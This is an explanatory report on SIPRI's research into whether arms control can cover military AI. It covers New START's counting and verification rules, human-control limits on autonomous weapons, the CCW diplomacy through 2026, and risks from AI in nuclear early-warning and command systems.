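# SIPRI's research on whether arms control can be adapted to military AI

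## Why AI is hard to fit into arms control

Arms control is agreed restraint on the development, spread or use of weapons, whether through treaties that cap an arsenal or voluntary commitments without legal force. Diplomats developed its methods for warships, missiles, mines and poison gas, and for about a decade they have discussed whether those methods can also cover military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of that discussion has concerned autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. Since 2023, it has widened to AI that helps people choose targets, plan operations and analyse intelligence, according to the summary of the latest Yearbook from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026).

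SIPRI is an independent institute, established in 1966, that studies conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament. Vincent Boulanin directs its Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme and has written or co-written many of its reports on AI. The first entry in SIPRI's dated list of AI publications, from May 2019, is the first of three regional volumes on AI and nuclear risk. A concluding report on nuclear risk followed in June 2020. That year SIPRI also published a study of human control over autonomous weapons, written with the International Committee of the Red Cross, and, in November, two reports on responsible AI, one on research and innovation and one on military best practice in the European Union. In March 2023 it addressed what international humanitarian law (IHL) permits, prohibits and requires for autonomous weapons. IHL is the law of armed conflict, and it requires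 attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. SIPRI's output rose sharply in 2025, with reports on nuclear escalation, autonomous weapons policy and the risks of civilian AI, and it published a report on military procurement in February 2026.

### A warhead cap, step by step

A classic arms control agreement defines an item, limits it, gives the parties a way to check compliance, and sets out what happens if one of them breaks the rules. New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian nuclear forces, had all of these. The two states signed it in April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011.

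The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (New START) needed a definition of a warhead that both sides could apply in the same way. Under Article III, the number of warheads on a missile is the number of re-entry vehicles mounted on it. A re-entry vehicle is the shell that protects a single warhead on its way back through the atmosphere. A heavy bomber counts as one warhead although it can carry 16 to 20. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, this is because both states normally keep bomber weapons in storage, so an inspector would find nothing on the aircraft to count. The bomber rule is arbitrary, but it yields the same total whoever does the counting. Under these counting rules, the treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads from February 2018, about 30 per cent below the previous treaty's ceiling.

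Checking relied on several overlapping methods. Each side told the other how many warheads sat on each missile, and missiles and bombers carried unique identifiers. Each side also monitored the other with satellites and other national means of surveillance, which both promised not to obstruct. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year. Up to ten of these were to missile, submarine and air bases, where they chose one missile at short notice and counted its re-entry vehicles, so a state that wanted to cheat could not know in advance which missile they would check. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles to protect secrets as long as inspectors could still count them.

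New START had a Bilateral Consultative Commission for disputes and let either state withdraw on three months' notice, but these provisions did not save the treaty. The two states agreed to stop inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic. Russia then refused to resume them, and in February 2023 it suspended the treaty while promising to stay under the caps. *The End of New START*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes how the United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections. The US State Department detected no Russian breakout, but in three successive annual reports it could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded that limit during parts of 2024. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *Kremlin Says US-Russia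 Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that, as of late September, the two countries had no nuclear arms control treaty in effect and had yet to start talks on a successor.

### The same steps applied to software

AI is hard to define for arms control. It is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to any particular weapon. States could unite behind "no gas" in war, but "no AI" would be closer to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization", because much military AI does work such as predicting when machines need maintenance, and the line between acceptable and unacceptable uses is unclear.

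Narrower definitions have also proved difficult. According to the 2025 paper *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation*, neither policymakers nor machine-learning researchers have a clear distinction between older autonomous weapons and those that run on modern AI models, many of them civilian in origin. No treaty makes this distinction. Cyber diplomacy is a discouraging precedent. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on information technology and security in 1998, but more than twenty years later states still had no agreed definition of a cyber weapon, according to *Modernizing Arms Control*, a 2020 study by Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

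A numerical limit also needs a unit to count. Each re-entry vehicle counts as one warhead, and building another warhead takes an industry. A trained model is a file that its holder can copy, install in a thousand drones as easily as in one, and delete before an inspection, so a limit on copies would constrain very little. Dan Smith, then SIPRI's director, made a similar point about new military technologies in general when the 2025 Yearbook appeared. He predicted that the "old largely numerical formulas of arms control will no longer suffice", as reported in the Northeast Herald article *New study shows use of AI enhances nuclear conflict risk*.

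Agreement is also harder to reach because private companies are driving AI, whereas two governments owned everything that New START counted. Drawing on an argument by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) warn in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that companies competing for primacy may undervalue national interests. They add that AI develops faster than negotiations proceed, so the technology may have moved on before the parties sign. Persi Paoli and colleagues found in 2020 that industry leaders were noticeably absent from talks on autonomous weapons, and suggested that governments might hesitate to put company experts on their delegations for fear of a conflict of interest.

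Verification is the hardest step. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, as Fujimoto and Benz recount. That worked because the missiles differed physically. A missile whose target a person has chosen and a missile that finds its own may differ only in software. Even if inspectors had access to the code, the owner could install a different version after they left, far faster than anyone could build more missiles. Inspectors also could not tell from the code how the system would behave in the field. Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that AI systems are more sensitive to context than traditional weapons and more likely to interact in surprising ways, which makes ordinary measures of reliability less useful. Interpretability research, which tries to work out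 how a model reaches its outputs, is in Fujimoto and Benz's judgement not yet mature enough to provide evidence that experts would universally accept.

Scharre and Lamberth consider four ways round this. States could accept intrusive inspections, but inspections will remain a weak solution until someone can reliably detect later software changes. They could regulate visible hardware instead, banning all small armed drones rather than only the "smart" ones, as Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile, not just those with nuclear warheads. They could set rules for outward behaviour, such as how uncrewed ships act near other vessels. But a software update could change that behaviour too, and no rival can observe AI inside a nuclear command system. Or they could control advanced chips while production still depends on a few suppliers.

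Of the four, the hardware ban is closest to New START's method because it gives inspectors an object to count. But it would require armies to give up remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous ones. That seems unlikely because, according to SIPRI, drone swarms are already routinely used in armed conflicts.

The difficulty of detecting violations also weakens enforcement. Scharre and Lamberth argue that, historically, states at war have kept to agreements mainly because they feared the enemy would respond in kind, and a government can respond only to a violation it has noticed.

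### Development, diffusion and use

In 2020, SIPRI looked beyond the finished weapon. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards, 2020) covers humanitarian and strategic risks. Humanitarian risks include a system mistaking a civilian for a fighter. Strategic risks include threats to strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or to build up their arsenals. Both kinds of risk can result from the development of AI, its diffusion to new owners, or its military use, which the report's second chapter treats as "risk vectors". The chapter also presents arms control as a process.

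Other work from the period helps show why a process might suit AI better than a single bargain. Scharre and Lamberth sort past agreements by stage: non-proliferation regimes restrict access to a technology, bans stop states from developing or stockpiling a weapon, limitation treaties cap the number of weapons, and other rules govern use in war. New START mainly limited numbers, and software is hardest to control that way. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe how delegates discussing autonomous weapons in 2018 divided a weapon's life into six stages, from political direction before development to assessment after use. The delegates thought industry standards were most relevant to research and testing, and international regulation to deployment and use. They saw a role for national regulation at every stage.

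The obstacles seem to matter more at some stages than at others. Easy copying mostly defeats attempts to stop AI from spreading, while IHL already covers a commander's decision to use a system, however many copies exist. Boulanin and colleagues wanted to address the earlier stages through responsible innovation, in which developers foresee and reduce harmful uses of their work. They did not mean it to replace the older methods. At a German Foreign Office conference in the same month, SIPRI's session covered familiar arms control tools alongside the newer approaches.

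### What a measure restricts and whether it binds

Debates on AI arms control often confuse what a measure restricts with whether it is legally binding, though either can change without the other. New START's limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads was a legal obligation until February 2026. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep observing the limit for a year after the treaty expired, without verification, which would have kept the restriction but not its legal force. President Trump said the idea sounded good, but the United States did not take up the offer before the treaty expired. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, reported that Christopher Yeaw, a US official, said on 17 February 2026 that he knew of no informal agreement to keep the caps.

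SIPRI uses "limit" to mean a restriction on what a system may be, or on where, when or against what armed forces may use it. A limit can be binding or voluntary. A voluntary norm is a shared expectation of conduct, such as a principle or a standard, that lacks the force of a treaty.

Scharre and Lamberth reviewed cases from antiquity to the present and concluded that an agreement's legal status has had little or no bearing on its success. States broke binding rules when they used gas in the First World War and bombed undefended cities in the Second, but they have complied with the Australia Group, an informal arrangement set up in 1985 to prevent exports that help make chemical or biological weapons. States can also leave treaties. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave a humanitarian arms control treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and by February 2026 five European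 states had left the ban on anti-personnel mines.

Still, the treaties' legal form gave American inspectors the right to enter Russian missile bases and made the five European states give formal notice before they left the mine ban. Such rights and duties are worth having, even if Russia's suspension in 2023 shows that a state can stop honouring them while a treaty is in force.

Confidence-building measures are steps, such as information exchanges or hotlines, that lower the risk of one state misreading another. They need not restrict anything, and most are voluntary. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest, for example, that governments publish their rules for AI in military decision support. New START, however, required an exchange of flight-test data on up to five missile tests a year.

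### Whether narrower limits escape the problem

Sceptics conclude that verifiable arms control for AI is infeasible. Civilians develop the technology, it spreads widely and inspectors cannot see it, so each state has to trust its rivals' word. States also rarely give up weapons that work, and many armed forces expect AI to be decisive. The political climate adds to the difficulty. *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli 2024) describes a decade in which treaties collapsed and talks to replace them stalled. Even Fujimoto and Benz, who want AI arms control, accept that it may be too early for it and point to confidence-building measures in the meantime.

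Scharre and Lamberth concede that a ban on all military AI is probably out of reach. They note that states have tried to control particular weapons, such as submarines, bombers, exploding bullets and poison gas, without banning the combustion engine or chemistry, and that some of those attempts succeeded. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has lasted because it is narrow. It covers only weapons intended to cause permanent blindness, so armies may still dazzle an enemy temporarily. States might likewise restrict only the uses of AI that they consider most dangerous or destabilising.

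Regulating specific uses is a good answer to the claim that general-purpose technology can't be controlled, but it does less to solve the problem of verification. Complete bans have also generally held up better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. The restrictions on submarines and aerial bombing were conditional in this way, and they broke down in wartime. Complicated rules have lasted longer where only two parties had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime, as with New START, but those conditions will seldom apply to military AI. Regulating specific uses can therefore mean banning one application outright, which may be simple enough to hold, or allowing it with limits on targets and circumstances, which has a much poorer record.

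Research institutes have proposed different ways to control military AI. UNIDIR researchers thought in 2020 that a single treaty was unlikely in the near future, and that "softer" tools had better short-term prospects despite being hard to verify and enforce. They also proposed that states extend the legal reviews already required for new weapons to AI that supports military decisions. SIPRI shared the interest in softer tools in its November 2020 report, but presented them as a way to achieve arms control objectives. In 2022, CNAS gave more attention to eventual limits on specific uses, and to export controls on chip-making that might keep such limits possible. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) presented the argument in an academic journal. A compendium by Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan, Blanchard and colleagues, which SIPRI lists for January 2025, surveys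 AI together with non-proliferation and disarmament.

By November 2025 SIPRI had widened the subject again. In *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) argue that advances in civilian AI can endanger peace, which a debate centred on military applications had largely overlooked. Their proposals start with responsible innovation, when there may be no weapon to define or count.

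## Limits on autonomous weapons through human control

The danger autonomous weapons pose depends on what people let them attack, where and for how long, so counting them would reveal little about it. In June 2020 SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, published *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report on how to limit the use of these weapons. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) based it on human control, meaning the measures by which people keep enough understanding of a weapon and influence over it to answer for its effects. They chose this concept partly because it let them avoid defining the technology, since new software would soon make a definition outdated.

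### What the user does not know

A soldier who fires an ordinary guided missile chooses the target, the time and the place. The user of an autonomous weapon switches it on, and it then attacks when its sensors detect something that matches its target profile, a stored description based on features such as heat, weight, speed or appearance. Because the environment in effect triggers the attack, the user does not know at activation exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where. Landmines, arguably one of the oldest and crudest autonomous weapons, work the same way.

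This makes IHL hard to apply. Civilian harm and military gain are not numbers that a program can simply weigh against each other. The facts can also change after activation. A house that enemy troops are using may be a lawful target, but it stops being one when they leave. It therefore matters when an attack legally begins. On one interpretation, it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, because from then on the weapon endangers anyone in its area who fits the target profile. On that reading, users must be able to make their legal judgements for the whole time the weapon is running.

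Experts consulted by SIPRI and the ICRC disagreed about whether better technology could solve these problems. Some thought that more sophisticated weapons would need less user control. Others held that IHL requires human judgement however sophisticated the weapon is. But both groups agreed on the kinds of control that users need at a minimum.

Boulanin and colleagues propose a two-part test. The user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the specific environment, which requires understanding both the weapon and where it is used. The user must also exercise judgement and intent in each attack, with enough influence over the weapon to act on them. An operator who approves every target on a screen without examining it might predict the results quite well but still fail the second requirement.

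That requirement has an ethical basis as well as a legal one. A weapon that fires whenever the data match a profile takes away the user's chance to show mercy where the law would permit an attack. A strict version of the ethical argument would require someone to reason about every use of force, which would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons except perhaps those that shoot down missiles, rockets or drones. The report does not go that far, but it treats weapons that target people as the most troubling.

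### Three kinds of control

Users can control an autonomous weapon's parameters by restricting its targets, area, running time and destructive effects. They can also require a fail-safe that makes the weapon shut down, return or destroy itself if it leaves its permitted area. They can control the environment by using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or by keeping civilians out with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings. They can also control the weapon through human-machine interaction, by supervising it and stepping in to veto an attack or switch the weapon off.

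Armed forces already combine these methods. Air-defence crews set the conditions under which their systems may fire, warn civilian aircraft away and watch the systems while they run. Armies cannot supervise mines in this way, so they relied on fences and warning signs. Those measures did not protect civilians well enough, and many states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

Boulanin and colleagues, drawing on a classification by Daniele Amoroso and colleagues, distinguish four levels of human control over weapons. A person may deliberate about every target, choose from the machine's list, approve the machine's choice, or only be able to veto it. A weapon that leaves people only a veto is autonomous. If the person who picks from a list or gives approval accepts the machine's calculation without scrutiny, the weapon is also autonomous in practice, even if its owner calls it remote-controlled.

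### A warship and a town

The right combination depends on the weapon, the environment and the user. Comparing a warship's missile defence with an anti-personnel weapon loitering over a town helps show why, though the report discusses the two types separately.

The ship's system attacks incoming missiles, which are military by nature and will not gain legal protection before the system fires. It stays on the ship, and the crew can activate it only when they expect an attack. At sea the navy can declare an exclusion zone, warn civilian ships and aircraft by radio, and watch for them on radar, so the environment is fairly predictable and easy to observe. An enemy may send decoys or jam signals, but the crew are on board and do not depend on a long radio link. They cannot assess each of many missiles in time, but strict limits on targets, area and running time, together with an empty exclusion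 zone, make up for that. The supervisor may need to do little more than switch the system off if something goes wrong. Boulanin and colleagues think even supervision might be unnecessary in some narrow cases involving weapons that attack only objects.

All this depends on the zone staying empty. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a warship with the Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a commercial airliner. The report cites the disaster as an example of operators trusting an automated system too little, but the disaster also shows that a warship can shoot down civilian aircraft that fly where it expects an attack.

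Almost every variable is less favourable over the town. The weapon looks for people, whose legal status can change in a moment. A fighter may surrender or fall wounded, and a civilian may pick up a rifle. Computer vision has improved greatly since 2020, but even with a perfect sensor, users could not know at activation whom the weapon would meet an hour later. The longer it loiters and the further it moves, the less reliable their original information becomes. Any explosion may hurt people nearby. Civilians live in the town, so the army cannot realistically exclude them, and buildings hide much of what is happening. The enemy can jam the link through which operators watch, and the operators will tire.

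A narrow target profile and a short flight would reduce the risk without giving the user reasonable certainty, and the army can do little to control the environment. The remaining option is control through human-machine interaction, and Boulanin and colleagues conclude that anti-personnel weapons are likely to need more of it in all circumstances. Either a supervisor must be able to intervene, or a person must choose each target by remote control, in which case the weapon is no longer autonomous.

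Jamming is a serious problem for this solution because operators who lose their link can no longer supervise the weapon. The weapon therefore needs a fail-safe, which over a town would have to break off the attack. Yet militaries value autonomy partly because it lets a weapon keep fighting where remote control is impossible. The controls can only partly replace one another, and according to the report, users are likely to need all three in most foreseeable situations.

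### How many people supervision takes

People are poor supervisors of machines because their attention wanders and they stop checking a system that is usually right. After American Patriot air-defence systems were involved in two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003, their commander asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Boulanin and colleagues therefore want several people to share the work, with separate responsibility for watching the targets, the surroundings and the machine. To work out how many, they take a formula from the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

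Nh = Nv + Np + 1

Nh is the number of people, Nv the number of vehicles and Np the number of payloads (the equipment the vehicles carry). The additional person is a safety officer. Two vehicles with one payload each need 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 people. A hundred such vehicles need 100 + 100 + 1 = 201.

The formula is nearly unworkable for drone swarms because each additional drone requires two more people, whereas much of the appeal of a swarm is that a few operators can direct many drones. An army that ignored the formula would have to compensate for thin supervision with tighter limits on where, when and against what the swarm could operate. Murphy and Burke found that having too many people also makes coordination inefficient.

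However, the formula is a weak basis for an international limit. It comes from a 2010 book on human-robot interaction in military operations and was meant to help people run robots safely and efficiently. The SIPRI and ICRC report contains no evidence that the formula holds for large numbers of drones that coordinate their own movements, and does not propose it as a rule.

### The evidence and the legal form

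The framework rests on legal analysis, research into how people work with machines, and a two-day expert workshop in Stockholm in June 2019. Participants worked through fictional but realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, varying factors such as civilian presence, target profile and sensor quality. They found that no single combination of controls was likely to suit every situation. The framework was not tested with real operators, and the report gives no measure, such as an acceptable error rate, for deciding when certainty is "reasonable". The research on human error is stronger because it draws on accidents as well as experiments, but it mainly shows how supervision fails and cannot establish that the three kinds of control together would be enough.

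Boulanin and colleagues leave open whether limits should be binding rules, standards or best practices. States disagreed about whether they needed new regulation at all, and the report recommends that they first clarify what IHL already requires. Boulanin and colleagues are firmer about what the limits should contain. They prefer limits on specific types of weapon and on the manner and circumstances of their use, along with requirements for human supervision. Specifying the criteria for human control in technical detail would be difficult and "perhaps counterproductive", because the right controls vary with the situation and the technology will change. They want rules to set out people's obligations because these will still apply after the software becomes obsolete.

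Flexible limits would leave each army largely to judge for itself whether its supervision was adequate. An inspector cannot see whether an operator thought before pressing a button, which adds to the verification problem. Most of the proposed limits also depend on circumstances, which makes them less likely to hold in war than a simple ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The report mentions excluding human targets as one possible measure but does not recommend a general prohibition.

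### From human control to two tiers

SIPRI later studied what IHL already requires. In 2021 Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac examined the limits IHL places on autonomous weapons and the human-machine interaction it calls for. The March 2023 study, by Bruun, Bo and Goussac, covered the weapons' development as well as their use.

In 2024 Laura Bruun examined a two-tier approach to regulation. The first tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that no one can use in compliance with IHL, and the second would place limits and requirements on all others. The controls from 2020 fit into the second tier, where a rule might, for example, require an exclusion zone or a supervisor. They also help identify candidates for the first tier, since a weapon should arguably be illegal if no combination of controls can make its effects reasonably certain. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*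 (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), a chapter of the latest SIPRI Yearbook, describes growing support for the two-tier structure, but states still disagree about which weapons and uses belong in each tier.

Blanchard and Goussac published *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* for SIPRI in September 2025, when the main diplomatic forum on these weapons had a year left to reach agreement. The forum is a group of governmental experts that has met since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, including blinding lasers. The group's mandate for 2024–26 was to formulate elements of an "instrument" by consensus, and it left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected possible wording in a document called the rolling text.

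### Agreement on a phrase

During 2025 most states in the group came to support the chair's phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". It accommodates both the states that had wanted "meaningful human control", which implies constant decision-making by a person, and those that thought the necessary involvement depended on the circumstances. The phrase is also close to the 2020 test, which requires influence over the weapon as well as judgement in its use, although Bruun and colleagues do not credit SIPRI with the wording.

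States still disagreed about the legal status of human control and judgement. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that IHL already implicitly requires them. The United States called them useful guidance on complying with the law but denied that they were existing obligations. India and Israel asked whether the phrase would apply to design and deployment as well as use. A treaty requiring human control would mostly spell out duties that armies already have if Austria is right, but would create new ones if the United States is.

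States disagreed even on how to describe the weapons. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", while most states feared that the word would exempt weapons that only injure people or damage property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets, because a broader one might include guided missiles. Others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it.

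In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to move towards negotiations based on the rolling text but did not specify whether the result should be binding. Other states considered existing law sufficient and wanted the group to keep clarifying how it applies. They have a point, since IHL already governs every attack and is the source of many of the controls in the 2020 framework. But states read that law differently, as their argument over human control shows, and clarification alone may not lead them to agree.

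The UN General Assembly had meanwhile opened a second forum, where decisions do not need consensus. In May 2025, 96 states attended two days of talks in New York, which also covered subjects that the CCW group largely leaves aside, such as police use of autonomous weapons and their spread to armed groups. Most states still preferred the CCW as the main forum. In December the Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for a resolution encouraging the CCW group to finish its work with a view to future negotiations. Russia voted against it, as did the United States, which had supported the previous year's resolution. Bruun and colleagues attribute the US shift partly to the change of administration.

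### How the mandate ended

In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a legally binding instrument should contain, taking a clear position on a question that it and SIPRI had left open six years earlier. The expert group adopted its report in September, after the United States and Russia had weakened the text, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026), an article in a newsletter from the advocacy group Lex International.

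The decision then passed to the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, describes an Ireland-led group's proposal to hold 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol. Fifty states had called for a strict negotiating mandate. The United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with IHL. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted almost twice as many states in favor of a binding instrument as had called for the strict mandate.

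The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement however many others support it. Russia had long been open about its lack of enthusiasm. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a Russian diplomat who said in 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". Løvold reports that on the last night, supporters of a treaty first gave up their demand for a binding protocol and proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts of that wording. By 3.30 on the morning of 21 November, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

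States agreed to spend two more years working out a possible accord by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners complained that the mandate had been diluted. The deleted words described the substance of both tiers, and any state can still veto restoring them.

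Supporters of a treaty could instead go to the General Assembly or negotiate outside the UN, as states did for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Either route would avoid the veto, but Russia and the United States would probably not join the resulting treaty, since they opposed even the Assembly's non-binding resolution in 2025.

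## AI in nuclear forces: transparency first, limits later

The CCW expert group discusses the harm that autonomous weapons might do in armed conflict, but not how military AI might affect relations between nuclear-armed states in peacetime or in a crisis. SIPRI studied that question in a two-year project funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. In the project's final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (June 2020), Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues asked how machine learning and autonomy might change strategic stability and the likelihood of nuclear war. They expected the answer to vary by region, since states differ in the size of their arsenals, how quickly they adopt technology and their relations with their neighbours.

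### Evidence from eight states

The project held workshops in Sweden on the Euro-Atlantic area, in China on East Asia and in Sri Lanka on South Asia, and another in New York that brought the regions together. Specialists in AI, arms control and nuclear strategy took part, and SIPRI published their views in three regional volumes before the final report. The team also collected open-source material on the eight states that openly possess nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan and North Korea. It left out Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. The project's participants and authors came from all eight states except North Korea.

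All eight states had made AI a priority. The United States had published by far the most detailed plans, and China and Russia seemed to measure their own against them. France and the United Kingdom had only begun to explain how their armed forces would use AI, India and Pakistan had published less still, and North Korea almost nothing. But even the most open governments wrote mainly about conventional and cyber weapons. They said little about what they would or would not let AI do in their nuclear forces, so the researchers had to infer some of their views from statements about autonomous weapons. In *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, SIPRI's press release for the report, Boulanin said that answers on when and how states would adopt AI for nuclear purposes "can only be speculative".

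### Where AI could enter

Nuclear forces have used automation since the 1960s. The Soviet Union and the United States both wanted to be able to launch their missiles before an incoming attack landed, which left little time to detect the attack and decide how to respond. Machine learning could extend this automation. In early warning, it could help detect missile launches in satellite and radar data. In command and control, the network through which leaders receive information and send orders, it could sort intelligence and suggest responses or, at the extreme, order a launch. In delivery, it could steer hypersonic missiles or uncrewed vehicles. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed.

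Boulanin and colleagues expected states to be slow to adopt AI in their nuclear forces, because nobody had a reliable way to test whether a machine-learning system was safe. But they feared that some states would lower their standards to stay ahead of their rivals.

### From a false alarm to a launch

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system gave a false warning of incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the warning made no sense and did not report it as an attack. A machine-learning system could produce a similar false alarm and make it harder for someone in Petrov's position to recognise it.

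No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so engineers would have to train an AI warning system largely on simulations, which reflect their own assumptions about how an enemy behaves. In a crisis, the system might wrongly report an attack because the situation was unlike its training data or because an enemy fed it false signals. Its operators could not see how it had reached that result, and they might have stopped questioning it if it had usually been right. If missiles were ready to launch on warning, leaders would have only minutes to find the mistake.

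AI could also mislead commanders in a conventional crisis. After a collision at sea, for instance, they might act too quickly on an AI assessment of the other side's intentions and start a fight that escalated into a nuclear war neither government wanted.

People could still stop this sequence at several points. Workshop participants doubted that any government would strike first just because an algorithm predicted an enemy attack. They thought leaders would look for confirmation from other sources, and might wait until early-warning systems detected an actual launch. This is somewhat reassuring about predictions but much less so about false alarms, which look like the confirmation leaders would be waiting for.

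### From a rival's research to a larger arsenal

A nuclear-armed state deters attack by being able to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. This second-strike capability depends heavily on weapons that are hard to find, such as submarines and mobile missile launchers. Suppose a rival invests in AI to analyse reconnaissance images for use only in conventional war. The first state cannot tell from outside what the software can do or how good it will become. If it concludes that its launchers may one day be easy to find, it may build more weapons, raise their alert level or automate part of its launch procedure, even before the rival has deployed anything.

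Those responses would also make a false alarm more dangerous, because missiles on high alert leave less time to discover an error and an automated launch procedure leaves fewer people to notice it.

Some evidence of this kind of reaction has appeared since 2020. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* cites a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, which argued for mobile land-based missiles partly because AI and better sensors might expose American submarines. Pakistan has developed missiles with multiple warheads, in part to counter Indian missile defences that incorporate AI. AI was not the only reason in either case. Large and varied arsenals will probably still be able to survive a first strike in the near term, but the smaller forces of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable.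 AI could also make both sides more secure if a weaker state used it to protect its forces and so restored a balance.

Boulanin and colleagues found it hard to imagine AI alone triggering nuclear use. Political tension, poor communication and misread signals would matter at least as much as AI. Several workshop participants thought the more credible danger was that a state losing a conventional war, partly because of its enemy's AI, would turn to nuclear weapons to compensate. These conclusions rest on history and expert discussion, since nobody has the data to calculate a probability. They suggest that older measures, such as lowering alert levels, would also reduce AI-related risks.

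### What states could do

A state could adopt many of the proposed safeguards without a rival's agreement. Among the technical ones, it could keep its early-warning systems separate from the systems that launch weapons, with people as the only link between them. It could use several types of sensor and cross-check the results of algorithms trained on different data. It could also test new systems for their limits as well as their abilities, and design displays that show operators what is happening.

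Under the proposed organizational measures, only humans would authorise a launch, and trained analysts would check any warning against human intelligence. Operators would also learn how their system fails, because automation often increases the need for training. Boulanin and colleagues also advised states to keep machine learning out of the most critical parts of their nuclear forces, above all command and control, until there is a reliable way to test it.

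Policy measures are harder because they touch on nuclear strategy. One is for every nuclear-armed state to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, as China and India do. Some Russian and American workshop participants opposed this, and the report said their governments were highly unlikely to agree. It also said it was unrealistic, for the time being, to expect the two countries to take their missiles off high alert.

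Transparency requires less of governments than limits do. They could publish their AI strategies and testing guidelines, name an official whom other states can contact about military AI, and explain how people control the AI in their early-warning systems. They could also announce exercises or seabed surveys by autonomous vehicles that a rival might mistake for preparations to attack. Experts from different countries could begin by discussing the risks informally, officials could join them later, and governments could eventually negotiate.

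The most ambitious proposals would set limits. States could ban fully automated nuclear command and control. Every workshop participant was uncomfortable with such automation. States could also keep autonomous surveillance vehicles out of certain areas, limit how long the vehicles may operate, or forbid AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems.

### Whether limits come last

Boulanin and colleagues grouped their recommendations into four steps. States and experts should raise awareness of the real risks, and governments should become more transparent and build confidence. They should work together on AI safety and beneficial uses, such as AI that helps verify arms control treaties. They should also agree on concrete limits to AI in nuclear forces.

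SIPRI's researchers justified this gradual approach mainly by the state of diplomacy. Treaties carry the most authority, but they take years to negotiate and may settle on very little. States can adopt their own measures quickly but can also drop them quickly. Confidence-building measures are a compromise that states can agree on more easily than on treaties. The available forums were also weak. The Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, had achieved nothing substantial in two decades, and the diplomats who review the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) might lack technical knowledge. The researchers saw more promise in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which can set up expert groups. Most workshop participants considered a new arms control agreement premature.

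Conditions have since worsened. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, cites the loss of New START and the 2026 NPT review conference, which ended without a consensus document. It still suggests that states may find more room to agree on AI in the nuclear domain than on other nuclear or AI questions.

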